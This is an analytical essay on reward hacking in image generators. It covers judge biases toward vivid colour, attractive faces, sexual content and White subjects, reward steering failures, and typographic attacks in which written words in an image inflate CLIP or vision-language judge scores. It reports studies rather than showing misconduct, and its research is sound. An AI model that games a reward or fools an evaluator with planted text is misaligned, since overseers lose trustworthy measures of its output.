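Krea's solution is to train on a narrower, deliberately chosen taste. In Guo and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1 Krea handled unconventional requests better than any other member of the FLUX family. It had also gone through preference training, so such training doesn't always destroy flexibility. But it started from a rawer version of FLUX than the others, and its training was probably lighter, so the narrower taste may not explain its flexibility. Breunig compared FLUX.1 Krea with an OpenAI model by trying to recreate just three photographs. For a picture of a cat, he found OpenAI's version more correct and Krea's more pleasing.

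Some evidence also suggests that most people don't want the AI look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model outperforms earlier open generators and matches closed ones such as FLUX1.1 pro in human preference tests. Black Forest Labs released the model, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, if ordinary raters like pictures without waxy skin and blurred backgrounds just as much, their taste can't explain those features. The features would have to come from prediction error in faulty scorers and filters.

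For Krea 2, Krea's later generator, Lee and colleagues used aesthetic filters only to remove extremely poor images, and they took all the human choices for preference training from in-house staff who knew the model's quirks. They treat appeal as subjective and score prompt-following separately, by checking each picture against the user's request. But they still score appeal with a Bradley–Terry model that gives each picture a single number for all users. They also trained a program that expands short prompts into detailed ones, and found that it could settle into one safe, high-scoring house style. They had to keep rewarding variety throughout training, because the pictures quickly became more alike when that reward was too small. An opinionated developer can evidently run into the same problem as one who follows public taste, but a user who dislikes the result can at least choose another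 generator.

### The case for majority taste

Guo and colleagues consider the objection that a judge should mark down blur, noise and bad lighting because they are technical flaws. They reply that, of the dimensions they tested, only lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and photographers use even that to convey motion or emotion. The reply seems fair when the user has asked for the effect. But some of their prompts ask for objects with warped proportions and details that dissolve into smudges, and a rater could understandably take the results for failures.

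The other objection is that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. Guo and colleagues answer that developers shouldn't sacrifice users with unusual needs, many of whom chose image generators for the control they offer. They also argue that a company may be protecting its own reputation when it decides which pictures are acceptable, and that users who keep getting polished pictures come to believe their own taste is wrong. Their experiments on judges and generators can't test this last claim, which is about how people change.

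Their most convincing reply is that a model can have a default for users who express no preference and still obey those who do. They report that Nano Banana and GPT-Image produce high-quality conventional pictures and also carry out unconventional requests.

This also limits the argument against one score for everybody. Most judges receive the prompt as well as the picture. If a user writes that the street should be murky, a universal judge can give the murky picture the highest score, because any careful rater would see that the user wants it. A single score necessarily fails only when users leave their taste out of the prompt. Two people who both type "a street at night" may want different pictures, and a judge that receives only the prompt and the picture can't distinguish between the two users.

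### Whether this is reward hacking

Whether these cases count as reward hacking depends on whose wishes define the true value. If the target is the user's request, ReNO's attractive faces for "a photo of an unattractive face" are a clear case, because the score rose while the pictures moved away from the prompt. Ranking a clean picture above a grainy photograph can lead to the same failure.

A developer who accepts this target should be careful about using one preference judge to check another. HPSv2.1, PickScore, MPS and HPSv3 tend to score attractive faces higher, so a generator that raises one score by making faces prettier will probably raise the others too. Human voters may not catch the problem either if they share the bias. A better check is to compare the picture with the request, which scorers without preference training, such as BLIP, did better than preference-trained ones in Guo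 and colleagues' tests.

If the target is the average person's choice, M equals V and the target error disappears by definition. Only prediction error can then produce reward hacking. A generator that produces ever more attractive people for the prompt "a photo of a face" is improving, if most people prefer the results. Users who want ordinary faces can still object to the developer's goal, but a more accurate judge would not help them. They would need a generator that reflects different preferences, or a way to specify their own preferences in this one.

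Even with the average person as the target, some results can still be reward hacking, because the average rater also reads the prompt. If most people would pick the plain face after reading "unattractive", ReNO's results are reward hacking on either target. Mannering and colleagues' participants saw no prompts that described individual faces, so their choices don't show which face people would pick after reading one.

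A developer may also want to measure something narrower than either of these, such as image fidelity. In Mannering and colleagues' study, participants favoured attractive faces even when instructed to judge fidelity. A generator could therefore climb a fidelity ranking by making prettier faces, which is reward hacking if the developer wanted fidelity, even though the voters would be happy with the pictures.

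## What generators change when a judge's score is raised

If the first of the three views is right, a picture whose score has gone up should contain something that natural images lack. If the second is right, it should look natural without being better, and if the third is right, it should be the kind of picture the judge's raters would have chosen. Few researchers designed their experiments to separate these possibilities, but the details of their methods often help. For example, an optimiser that never uses the judge's gradient has no direct way to find adversarial noise, and a generator with fixed weights can only make pictures that it could already make.

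### Brighter or dimmer, depending on the judge

*Follow-Your-Preference* tests selection almost in isolation, because it never uses a judge's gradient. For each prompt and incomplete picture, the generator made 16 candidates from different starting noise. A judge scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the preferred and rejected images for direct preference optimisation. The experiment covered nine judges and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

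GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, composition and colour. With BrushNet, the version trained on HPSv2's choices averaged 81.3 for colour, against 70.6 for the version trained on PickScore's choices. The HPSv2 version also scored higher for brightness (79.2 against 73.5) and composition (83.0 against 75.0). With FLUX.1 Fill, the three gaps were about a point or less. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, ranked the versions in the same order in every case, with smaller differences.

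These ratings leave out the untuned generators, so they don't show whether PickScore makes pictures duller than they were before tuning or just less vivid than HPSv2 does. The paper's tuned BrushNet runs also used a learning rate 100 times higher for HPSv2 than for PickScore. If the rated pictures came from those runs, part of the gap reflects how strongly training on each judge's choices changed the generator.

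A comparison at equal settings is more reliable, and it suggests that training on one judge's choices can indeed lower the other's score. On BrushNet, training on PickScore's choices lowered the average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, while training on randomly chosen pairs left it at 27.50. On FLUX.1 Fill, training on either judge's choices raised the other's score. PickScore's choices raised the HPSv2 score slightly, and HPSv2's choices raised the PickScore score more than PickScore's own choices did.

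Perhaps each judge gives its highest scores at a certain level of colour and detail, and HPSv2's level is higher than PickScore's. BrushNet's vibrant pictures may lie between the two levels, so HPSv2 would favour more colour and detail and PickScore less. FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures may lie below both. GPT-4's ratings of overall quality, out of 100, are consistent with this. HPSv2's choices raised BrushNet only from 79.4 to 79.9, while PickScore's raised it to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill started at 83.9 and rose to 84.7 with HPSv2 and 84.2 with PickScore. So a judge's bias towards colour can help a generator less when its pictures are already vivid.

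Departure from natural images explains little of this, because every candidate was an ordinary output and the direction of the change depended on the judge. Han and colleagues showed with FlowDPO that preference optimisation can by itself push samples off the manifold of natural images. The random pairs don't rule that out, since their pushes largely cancel out. But such drift doesn't explain why optimising for one judge produces brighter pictures than optimising for another.

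If two judges disagree about colour, at least one of them must be wrong about natural images. Each could still match its own raters' preferences, since the raters were different people with different instructions. This can be checked with data from the 2026 extension of *Follow-Your-Preference*, in which GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each judge's training data. The table gives the average rating of the preferred images minus that of the rejected ones.

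| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Dataset v2 (for HPSv2) | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic (for PickScore) | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

HPSv2's raters did tend to choose the more vivid picture, which fits the third view, but they may have chosen it for reasons other than vividness. The dataset mixes pictures from many generators, and the better generators may also have produced more colourful pictures. In that case, HPSv2 learned to use colour as a stand-in for quality, a prediction error that shows up once someone optimises a generator for HPSv2's score.

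Pick-a-Pic's preferred images are no dimmer than the rejected ones, and only very slightly less colourful. The paper attributes the biases of both HPSv2 and PickScore to their training data, but that explanation fits only HPSv2. To the extent that raising PickScore really lowers colour, the cause is more likely an error in the judge than the taste of Pick-a-Pic's users.

*Follow-Your-Preference* also tested larger training sets and stronger selection through more candidates per prompt. With HPSv2 as the selecting judge, Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and PickScore improved with both kinds of increase, but GPT-4's rating fell markedly in the later stages. A developer who relied on those three held-out judges would have missed the decline. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of comparisons, only slightly more often than HPSv2 (82%).

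The same paper tried averaging the ranks that all nine judges gave to each candidate. By GPT-4's rating, the average did about as well as the better single judge for each generator (82.2 for BrushNet and 84.6 for FLUX.1 Fill), and the developer didn't have to know which judge suited which generator. Averaging partly cancels opposite biases but keeps the ones the judges share. In the 2026 extension, the plain average scored higher than a calibrated version on the public judges but lower by GPT-4's rating, which the paper attributes to remaining reward hacking. The paper's improved version of the average amplified the shared biases, so the developers gave extra weight to two scorers trained only to match images with text.

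### Vivid scenes and plain ones

Reinforcement learning also raises a score without using the judge's gradient. Hong and colleagues applied it to Janus-Pro, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model generates a sentence. They trained separate copies on three judges: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects the prompt mentions; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt. They trained another copy on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

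Each copy improved mainly on scores related to the one it trained on. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for fit to the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA, which predicts image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

The copy trained on HPS produced images with vibrant backgrounds and striking, often oversaturated colours. The copies trained on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested object. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS made the gains steadier, but the colours remained oversaturated.

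A plain picture of a cow in the middle of the frame is natural, and an object detector can easily find the cow. A shift toward such pictures is an on-manifold change, meaning that the images still look like natural ones. Raters' taste can't explain the shift when the judge is Grounding DINO, which learned to locate objects, not to predict preferences. The detector ignores nearly everything in the picture except the object it is locating. Because these copies also matched their prompts better, whether the result is reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted.

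The colours under HPS are harder to classify. Hong and colleagues call the oversaturated pictures unrealistic, but they don't measure how far any picture lies from natural images. Some of the colours may never occur in photographs, and others may be no stronger than those of a sunset.

As a further check, GPT-4o rated the pictures on WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. Hong and colleagues report results for two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about one billion and seven billion parameters. ArtifactReward, in the last three rows of the table, is an extra score that penalises visible faults.

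| Trained on | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.4420 | 0.5800 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.4255 | 0.6605 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.3150 | 0.5550 | 0.4470 | 0.6295 |
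| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5600 | 0.4665 | 0.6355 |

By GPT-4o's ratings, training on HPS improved the smaller model in every respect, including visual appeal, which rose from 0.3790 to 0.6115. The larger model also gained appeal (from 0.5528 to 0.6530) but became less realistic and less consistent with its prompts, so only the larger model clearly shows reward hacking on this test. The smaller model started out poor, so many changes that raise the HPS score may also improve its pictures.

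The smaller model's results also show that a lower score from a held-out judge doesn't always mean a worse picture. With HPS training, the model scored lower on objects and prompt matching, but GPT-4o rated its consistency higher. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Faults that the scores don't penalise

Every run also produced pictures with broken structure, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people considered sound and one they considered faulty, both for the same prompt. The table shows how often each judge scored the sound image higher and how often it scored the faulty one higher.

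| Judge | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, which is statistically no better than chance. Some of its mistakes were large. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the sound image 0.2272 and the faulty one 0.2896. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, but when the scores within a pair differed, the sound image usually scored higher.

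Hong and colleagues describe the faults as a loophole that the generator exploits. For the scores they trained on, however, the counts suggest that training leaves faults uncorrected rather than encouraging them. A score that is as likely to be higher for the sound picture as for the faulty one rewards neither adding faults nor removing them. The Aesthetic Score is more worrying because it rated the faulty picture higher in 118 of 202 pairs, more often than chance would readily explain. Optimising it could well make faults more common.

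The faults were probably there before training, which seems to have mostly left them in place. The 1B model's score on EvalAlign, a test of how faithfully pictures represent real things, changed little. It was 0.7642 before training, and afterwards it was 0.7569 with HPS, 0.7560 with ORM and 0.7832 with Grounding DINO.

This complicates the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold exploits. No ordinary photograph shows a human body merging into a bear's head, so the picture isn't a natural image. But if the pretrained generator already makes such pictures, they fall within its normal output, which researchers use as a practical substitute for natural images. A KL penalty would then preserve these faults, while a judge that detects them can help correct them.

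### What a penalty for faults repairs

ArtifactReward is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of a "no", relative to the two possible answers:

ArtifactReward = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Training changes only the wording of the question put to the model. An automatic procedure starts with a simple question, collects wrong answers, asks for suggestions about what went wrong, and keeps the rewritten questions that best separate sound images from faulty ones. It needs only about 200 labelled images. The final question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, so it should in principle avoid penalizing some of the unconventional images that HPSv3 marks down.

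Its 80% accuracy on the pairs may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't describe how they kept the tuning images separate from the test pairs. Still, adding it to training had a large effect. With HPS on the smaller model, GPT-4o's rating for realism increased from 0.4515 to 0.5760, while its rating for consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.2960 to 0.3000. Visual appeal fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

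WISE also combines the ratings into one score, with weights of 0.7 for consistency, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for appeal. For the run with HPS, this score rose from 0.3587 to 0.3799. Higher realism added about 0.025 and higher consistency only about 0.003, while lower appeal subtracted about 0.006. Anyone who saw only the combined score might think the generator had become much better at following prompts.

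The larger model shows a similar pattern. HPS training had lowered both its realism and its consistency. With the ArtifactReward penalty, which was designed to repair realism, realism rose to 0.6605, far above the untrained model's 0.5470. Consistency rose only to 0.4255, recovering about half of its loss and staying below the untrained model's 0.4340.

Two facts weaken this as evidence about neglected prompts. First, some WISE prompts describe their subject indirectly, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", where the picture should show mooncakes. A penalty for visible faults can't teach a generator what people eat at a festival, so it couldn't improve part of the consistency score. Second, the loss in consistency on the larger model was small (0.018 before the penalty).

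The penalty sometimes improved fit to the prompt too. With Grounding DINO on the smaller model, consistency rose from 0.2905 to 0.3150, perhaps because a misshapen object is harder to recognise. On a second benchmark, rated by two fine-tuned language models, the HPS run improved from 0.4240 to 0.4464 in visual quality and from 0.5067 to 0.5089 in fit to the prompt. All of these results depend on models' ratings. ArtifactReward is itself a vision-language model and may share blind spots with GPT-4o.

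### The people in the picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied changes in sexual content, which a fault detector would not be expected to catch. They kept three fast generators fixed (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α) and used ReNO to optimise the starting noise for 100 steps. Their prompts asked for full-body photos of men or women doing everyday things, such as eating a pizza or holding a book, and many specified a race. A classifier checked each picture for sexual content before and after optimisation. A second program measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

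PickScore had the strongest effect, raising the share of pictures with sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. With PixArt-α, the overall share of pictures with sexual content rose by 25 points. Examples include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity that the prompts had not requested.

Abdel Magid and colleagues added a control score that depends only on the image's fine detail, to see what noise optimisation does when the score has no learned preferences. The main text describes the control as rewarding fine detail, but the supplement's formula penalises it. Either version would serve as a control, since neither learned anything from people. But the paper gives the control's results only in a chart, so it's hard to tell exactly how much of the change would have happened without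 a learned judge.

The nudity in these pictures is not adversarial noise, and because a frozen generator produced them all, they are on-manifold at least in the weakest sense. It is less clear whether the users whose choices trained PickScore would have chosen them. Those users wrote their own prompts, and some were evidently seeking sexual images, since Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier work that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore may have learned to reward sexual content when users asked for it, and then rewarded it for prompts about pizza too. If most people who ask for a picture of a woman eating pizza would reject a nude, rewarding one is a prediction error, even though the error began with users' real choices.

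### Race and gender

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether optimisation changes who appears in a picture. They searched for starting noise that made a generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. Then they optimised that noise for each judge's score, using the same prompt. To classify the person's apparent race and gender, they compared CLIP's representation of the picture with its average representation of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

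After optimisation with either HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share relabelled as White was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP score. Subjects who started out White almost always stayed White. Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men.

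The generator's default could explain some of this, but the direction of the change also depends on the judge. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for the starting noise because generators rarely produce varied people from neutral prompts. Any further change to such unusual noise might return the picture to the generator's default. If that were the whole explanation, optimising for a lower score should also have made the subjects White. When the researchers tried this, the subjects mostly kept their non-White classification, and with HPS and ImageReward more images of non-Black subjects came to be classified as Black.

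The exact percentages need more caution. The classifications came from CLIP, and HPS is built on CLIP. HPSv2 also tends to score bright pictures higher, and brighter lighting on a face may have influenced the classifier. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected skin tone as a measure because lighting affected it so much. The optimisation also weighted the judges differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

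### Scoring without optimising

The most useful part of the study for separating the three views involves no optimisation at all. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing images in which the people differ mainly in race and gender, then fitted each judge's scores with the formula

score = b₀ + b₁ · race + b₂ · gender + b₃ · (race × gender) + remainder

A judge that ignored race and gender would give values near zero for b₁, b₂ and b₃. The actual values often differed significantly from zero, with the largest effects on prompts that named an occupation. Scores for each gender were relatively higher in occupations where that gender is the majority, according to US employment statistics. However, judges still gave men the higher score in a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, but did not give women the higher score in occupations with a male majority. The effects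 were weaker when the pictures showed uniforms and workplaces, which give the judge other cues.

HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest even for prompts with negative adjectives such as "dishonest", so the adjective doesn't explain the higher scores for White subjects. VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype about character than a general preference for certain faces.

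No optimiser made these images, so reward hacking can't have pushed them out of the natural range. Most of them are synthetic, and Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that some prompts may be unfamiliar to the judges. The audit is still good evidence for the second view's central claim that judges are wrong about ordinary-looking images. The third view may explain where the errors come from, since other researchers have found racial and gender preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore.

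The audit predicts the drift towards White subjects well, but the reverse experiment less well. If Asian subjects receive the lowest scores, lowering the score should turn more people Asian, yet the paper reports a shift towards Black subjects. The gradient depends on both the average score of each group and what the generator can easily change in a given starting picture. An audit of finished pictures may therefore show that a judge is biased without showing exactly how an optimiser will change the pictures.

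### Steering towards a distant class

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a 2026 case study, offers better support for the first view. The generator receives an ImageNet class label, such as "panda", and a judge steers the sample towards a prompt that describes another class, such as "lion". *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the prompt affects the image only through the judges. This makes it easy to tell what the judge contributed.

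The case study covers 50 combinations of class and prompt. Steering worked when the names of the class and prompt were close by CLIP's distance measure. For example, panda samples moved towards lions, and a classifier not used in the steering assigned "lion" a probability of 0.81.

Beyond a certain distance, the HPSv2 score stayed high at 0.34, close to its value when class and prompt match. But two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class an average probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward scored the samples at −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched ones. DINOv2, a network that represents images by their visual features, placed the samples far from both classes. The same pattern appeared when PickScore was used for steering.

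The combined evidence suggests that steering produced unfamiliar images that HPSv2 and PickScore still scored highly. The raters' taste is an unlikely cause, because someone who asks for one animal has little reason to choose a picture that resembles neither that animal nor the original one. However, a sample far from both classes could still be a natural picture of something else, and some samples probably contained traces of the target, since a probability of 0.14 is well above chance for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

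In the example where a panda becomes a lion, the generator had the label "panda", which makes a lion a very improbable output. The sample still ended up as a recognisable lion, so leaving the reference distribution can be what the user wants.

The case study acknowledges that it covers only one generative setup and that all four checks come from models with related, CLIP-style pretraining, so it treats the checks as proxies for the truth. It also tests adding a classifier's estimate of class validity to the judge's score. Giving this term more weight preserves the class better but lowers the score, which the paper describes as a tradeoff rather than a fix.

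### The sampler's share of the blame

The judge may not be the only thing at fault when steering goes wrong. To sample correctly from the optimum under a KL penalty, a program should follow the gradient of

log of the average of exp(R(x)/β), taken over the finished images x that the current noisy sample could become

The program can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates it from a few finished images, or just one. With one image, the expression reduces to R(x)/β, and the program just raises that image's score. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) argue in *Are we really tilting?* that this kind of approximation causes reward hacking in guided sampling, by which they mean that the sampler increases the reward at the expense of fidelity to what the generator learned.

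Their argument applies to prompts far from what the generator usually makes. For example, a generator with the label "panda" almost never makes a fire engine. If the prompt asks for one and the penalty is moderate, the exact optimum will consist almost entirely of pandas, perhaps with more red in the background. Samples that resemble neither would be rare, so if a real sampler produces many of them, the sampler's approximation is a plausible cause.

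The judge still contributes to the failure, because HPSv2 scored the distant samples almost as high as a genuine match. If it had scored them as failures, raising the score would not have favoured them. A better sampler could keep such pictures rare, but their scores would still be wrong. It also would not remove the overrated pictures that the generator makes often, because the exact optimum favours those too.

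*Steered Not Stirred* compares methods by reporting each at the steering strength whose samples are closest to the ideal tilted distribution. This is a sensible precaution, because choosing the strength with the highest score would tend to select runs that were steered too strongly.

### Selection compared with gradients

If gradients add exploits of their own, pictures found by gradient methods should do worse on held-out judges than pictures found by selection. Comparisons are mixed. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), which introduced the type of sampler used in the case study, compares steering with best-of-n selection. With the same amount of computation, steering reached higher scores from the judge it was following.

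The held-out scores also rose in many cases, and the paper reports no decline on any of them. Pictures steered by HPSv2 or PickScore scored higher on the other judge than the best of 1,000 did. If the gain from steering were mostly noise that exploited one judge, it probably wouldn't have appeared in the other judge's scores. The agreement is more convincing because the two judges have different colour biases. But both are built on CLIP, and an adversarial pattern that fools one model sometimes fools a related one.

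*IDRF* (2026) found a less favourable result for gradient methods that optimise each picture separately. It used CLIP score to push an ImageNet generator towards pictures with requested attributes, and kept ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 as held-out judges. ReDGE, which optimises each picture when generating it, reached the highest CLIP score but did worse on all three held-out judges than the paper's own method, which fine-tunes the generator. Optimising a single picture can raise its score through changes that work only for that picture, whereas fine-tuning needs changes that raise the score across many pictures.

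The extra CLIP score could come from noise or from natural-looking content that CLIP overrates, and the held-out scores don't show which. A more informative test would have people rate best-of-n and steered images that received the same score from the same judge. If people disliked both sets equally, the exploit would have to be present in images the generator already makes. If they disliked only the steered images, the gradient would be the likely cause.

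## Images that raise their score with written words

Ordinary photographs often contain writing, such as shop signs, number plates and labels, so a constraint that only keeps pictures natural-looking won't necessarily remove legible text. That text can name something the picture doesn't show. Suppose the prompt asks for a bowl of peas, and a judge raises its score for an empty table because a card on it bears the word "peas". The picture looks natural, so this is the kind of mistake the second view predicts. Raters' taste is an unlikely cause, because anyone can see that there are no peas. Vivid colours and attractive faces are a less clear test, because some people do think they improve a picture.

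### How a word can stand in for an object

Researchers first studied this weakness in CLIP, the network behind several of the judges. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the image, so learning to read probably helped CLIP match the two. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that single units inside CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's summary of the work describes one unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. In two simpler cases described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod and a dog with the word "pizza" as a pizza. OpenAI calls these typographic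 attacks and notes that they need only pen and paper.

As a rough model, let p be the judge's response to a depicted object and q its response to the object's written name. If the score depends on p + q, an optimiser can raise either term, and will raise whichever is easier to change through the generator. When the user wanted only the object, q is part of the judge's error, as defined under the second view.

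CLIP contains information that could separate written words from visual content. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) credits Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with showing in 2022 that CLIP's processing of the two is separable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites later research that traced the effect of written words to particular attention heads in CLIP's later layers. Attention heads are the components that pass information between parts of the image. The weakness persists across model sizes. The same paper cites SCAM, a benchmark on which written labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

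Optimising an image against CLIP can make words from the prompt appear as writing in the image, even when no one asked for text. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows this with VQGAN+CLIP, an early method that adjusts an image until CLIP matches it to a prompt. Pictures made for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained those written words as well as the requested objects.

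PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP and may have inherited its weakness to written words. But training on human choices could have reduced it if raters regularly rejected pictures with stray captions.

### The generator that wrote the number

A clearer case of words replacing content comes from Black and colleagues, whose training method the first section described only in outline. They call it denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. Their generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, makes a picture in 50 steps with a little random noise at each, so the probability p of any particular step has an exact formula. DDPO changes the generator's weights in the direction

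average of r · [sum over steps of the gradient of log p(next state | current state, prompt)]

Here a state is the partly denoised picture, and r is the final score minus the running average for the same prompt, divided by the spread of those scores. Training therefore makes the steps that produced a below-average picture less probable.

Each round used 256 new pictures. The more effective of two versions split them into four batches and updated the weights after each. Because these updates changed the weights after the pictures were made, it multiplied each step's contribution by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. It clipped that ratio to within 0.0001 of 1, which kept the updates small.

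Black and colleagues trained separate generators on several scores, with very different results.

| Score | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|
| Small file size after JPEG compression | Backgrounds disappeared and subjects became smooth |
| Large file size after JPEG compression | Sharp edges and fine noise appeared, and eventually nothing was recognisable |
| Aesthetic Score | Naturalistic pictures became artistic drawings |
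| Match between LLaVA's description and a prompt about an animal's activity | Pictures followed the prompt better and looked more like cartoons |
| The same kind of match, with prompts that asked for a number of animals | Writing that resembled the requested number appeared |

On the first three scores, DDPO beat repeatedly retraining the generator on its own pictures with more weight given to high-scoring ones. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the mean Aesthetic Score from 5.95 to 6.63, while a form of reward guidance reached 6.14. The drift towards drawings fits the third view fairly well, because the images people rated highest for the Aesthetic Score were mostly artworks.

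The fourth experiment paired 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. A program called BERTScore measured how well LLaVA's description of each picture matched the prompt. Much of the improvement was real. The original generator had never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but the trained one improved on it by learning from other prompts. It also handled activities outside the training set, such as a duck taking an exam. Black and colleagues suggest two reasons why the pictures took on a cartoon style, which the score did not directly reward. Animals doing human activities may appear mostly in cartoons in the generator's original training data. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, which, unlike the first explanation, would be an error in the judge.

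The counting prompts had the form "n animals". In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a picture of eight turtles. The generator had learned to write an approximation of "six turtles" instead of drawing the correct number. Black and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA's vulnerability to typographic attacks.

The scoring method may also have contributed. It was the recall version of BERTScore, which looks for the best match in the description for each word of the prompt. Suppose LLaVA had accurately described the picture as "eight turtles under the words 'six turtles'". That description contains every word of the prompt, and the extra words would lower the score little or not at all. So the picture could have scored high even with an accurate description, because the comparison doesn't separate what a picture shows from what is written in it.

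The first view is of little help here. The spelling is unnatural, but the score presumably rose because the letters resembled the right words, and correct spelling would have raised it at least as much. A realism constraint that corrected the lettering might therefore make the exploit more effective. By contrast, a realism constraint would remove the noise from the large-file generator's images.

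A KL penalty would discourage captions somewhat, since the original model rarely adds them to pictures for "six turtles", but the penalty is limited. If one picture in 1,000 already had such a caption, always adding one would incur a penalty of about 6.9β, where β is the penalty's weight and 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. Captions would still be worth adding if they raised the score by more than that. Black and colleagues used no such penalty. They cite research suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping training early, and for their sample pictures they picked by hand the last version of the model before quality began to deteriorate.

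Counting also caused trouble with a different judge, ImageReward. The DDPO paper compared its method with DPOK, a similar method that other researchers developed at the same time and that uses a KL penalty. For the comparison, one generator was trained with ImageReward on four prompts, with the Aesthetic Score as a held-out judge. DDPO did better overall, but for "four wolves in the park", the only prompt that tested counting, the Aesthetic Score had begun to fall by the time ImageReward had scored 25,000 pictures.

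The turtles are only an example. The paper doesn't report how often the generator wrote numbers, or how the same picture would have scored without the writing.

### Whether current judges still respond to writing

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of added writing in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They used DALL-E 3 to generate 500 pictures, 100 in each of five categories, after changing parts of many of the instructions so that the pictures would fit the original instructions to varying degrees. Human raters gave an average of 2.57 for fit. Eight vision-language models then scored each picture from 0 to 5 against the original instruction, with and without added writing. The writing was the whole instruction in one condition and the phrase "Reference Image" in another. The table averages the published category scores for seven of these models.

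| Judge | No added writing | "Reference Image" | Whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.77 |

The instruction raised every average, although writing it on a picture can't correct a missing object or a wrong count. These figures overstate the typical effect, because Hwang and colleagues tried five positions for the text and reported the most effective one for each judge and category. But they chose the position of the phrase "Reference Image" in the same way, and it hardly changed most of the scores. The meaning of the words must therefore have mattered, at least for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and the two LLaVA models.

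The evidence for the GPT-4.1 models is weaker. A plain black border raised GPT-4.1's average to 1.89 and GPT-4.1-mini's to 1.76, about as much as, or more than, the written instruction did. These judges may be responding to almost any change in the picture, especially when the experimenters report the most effective setting. Writing a single keyword, such as "cat", had a smaller and less consistent effect than the whole instruction.

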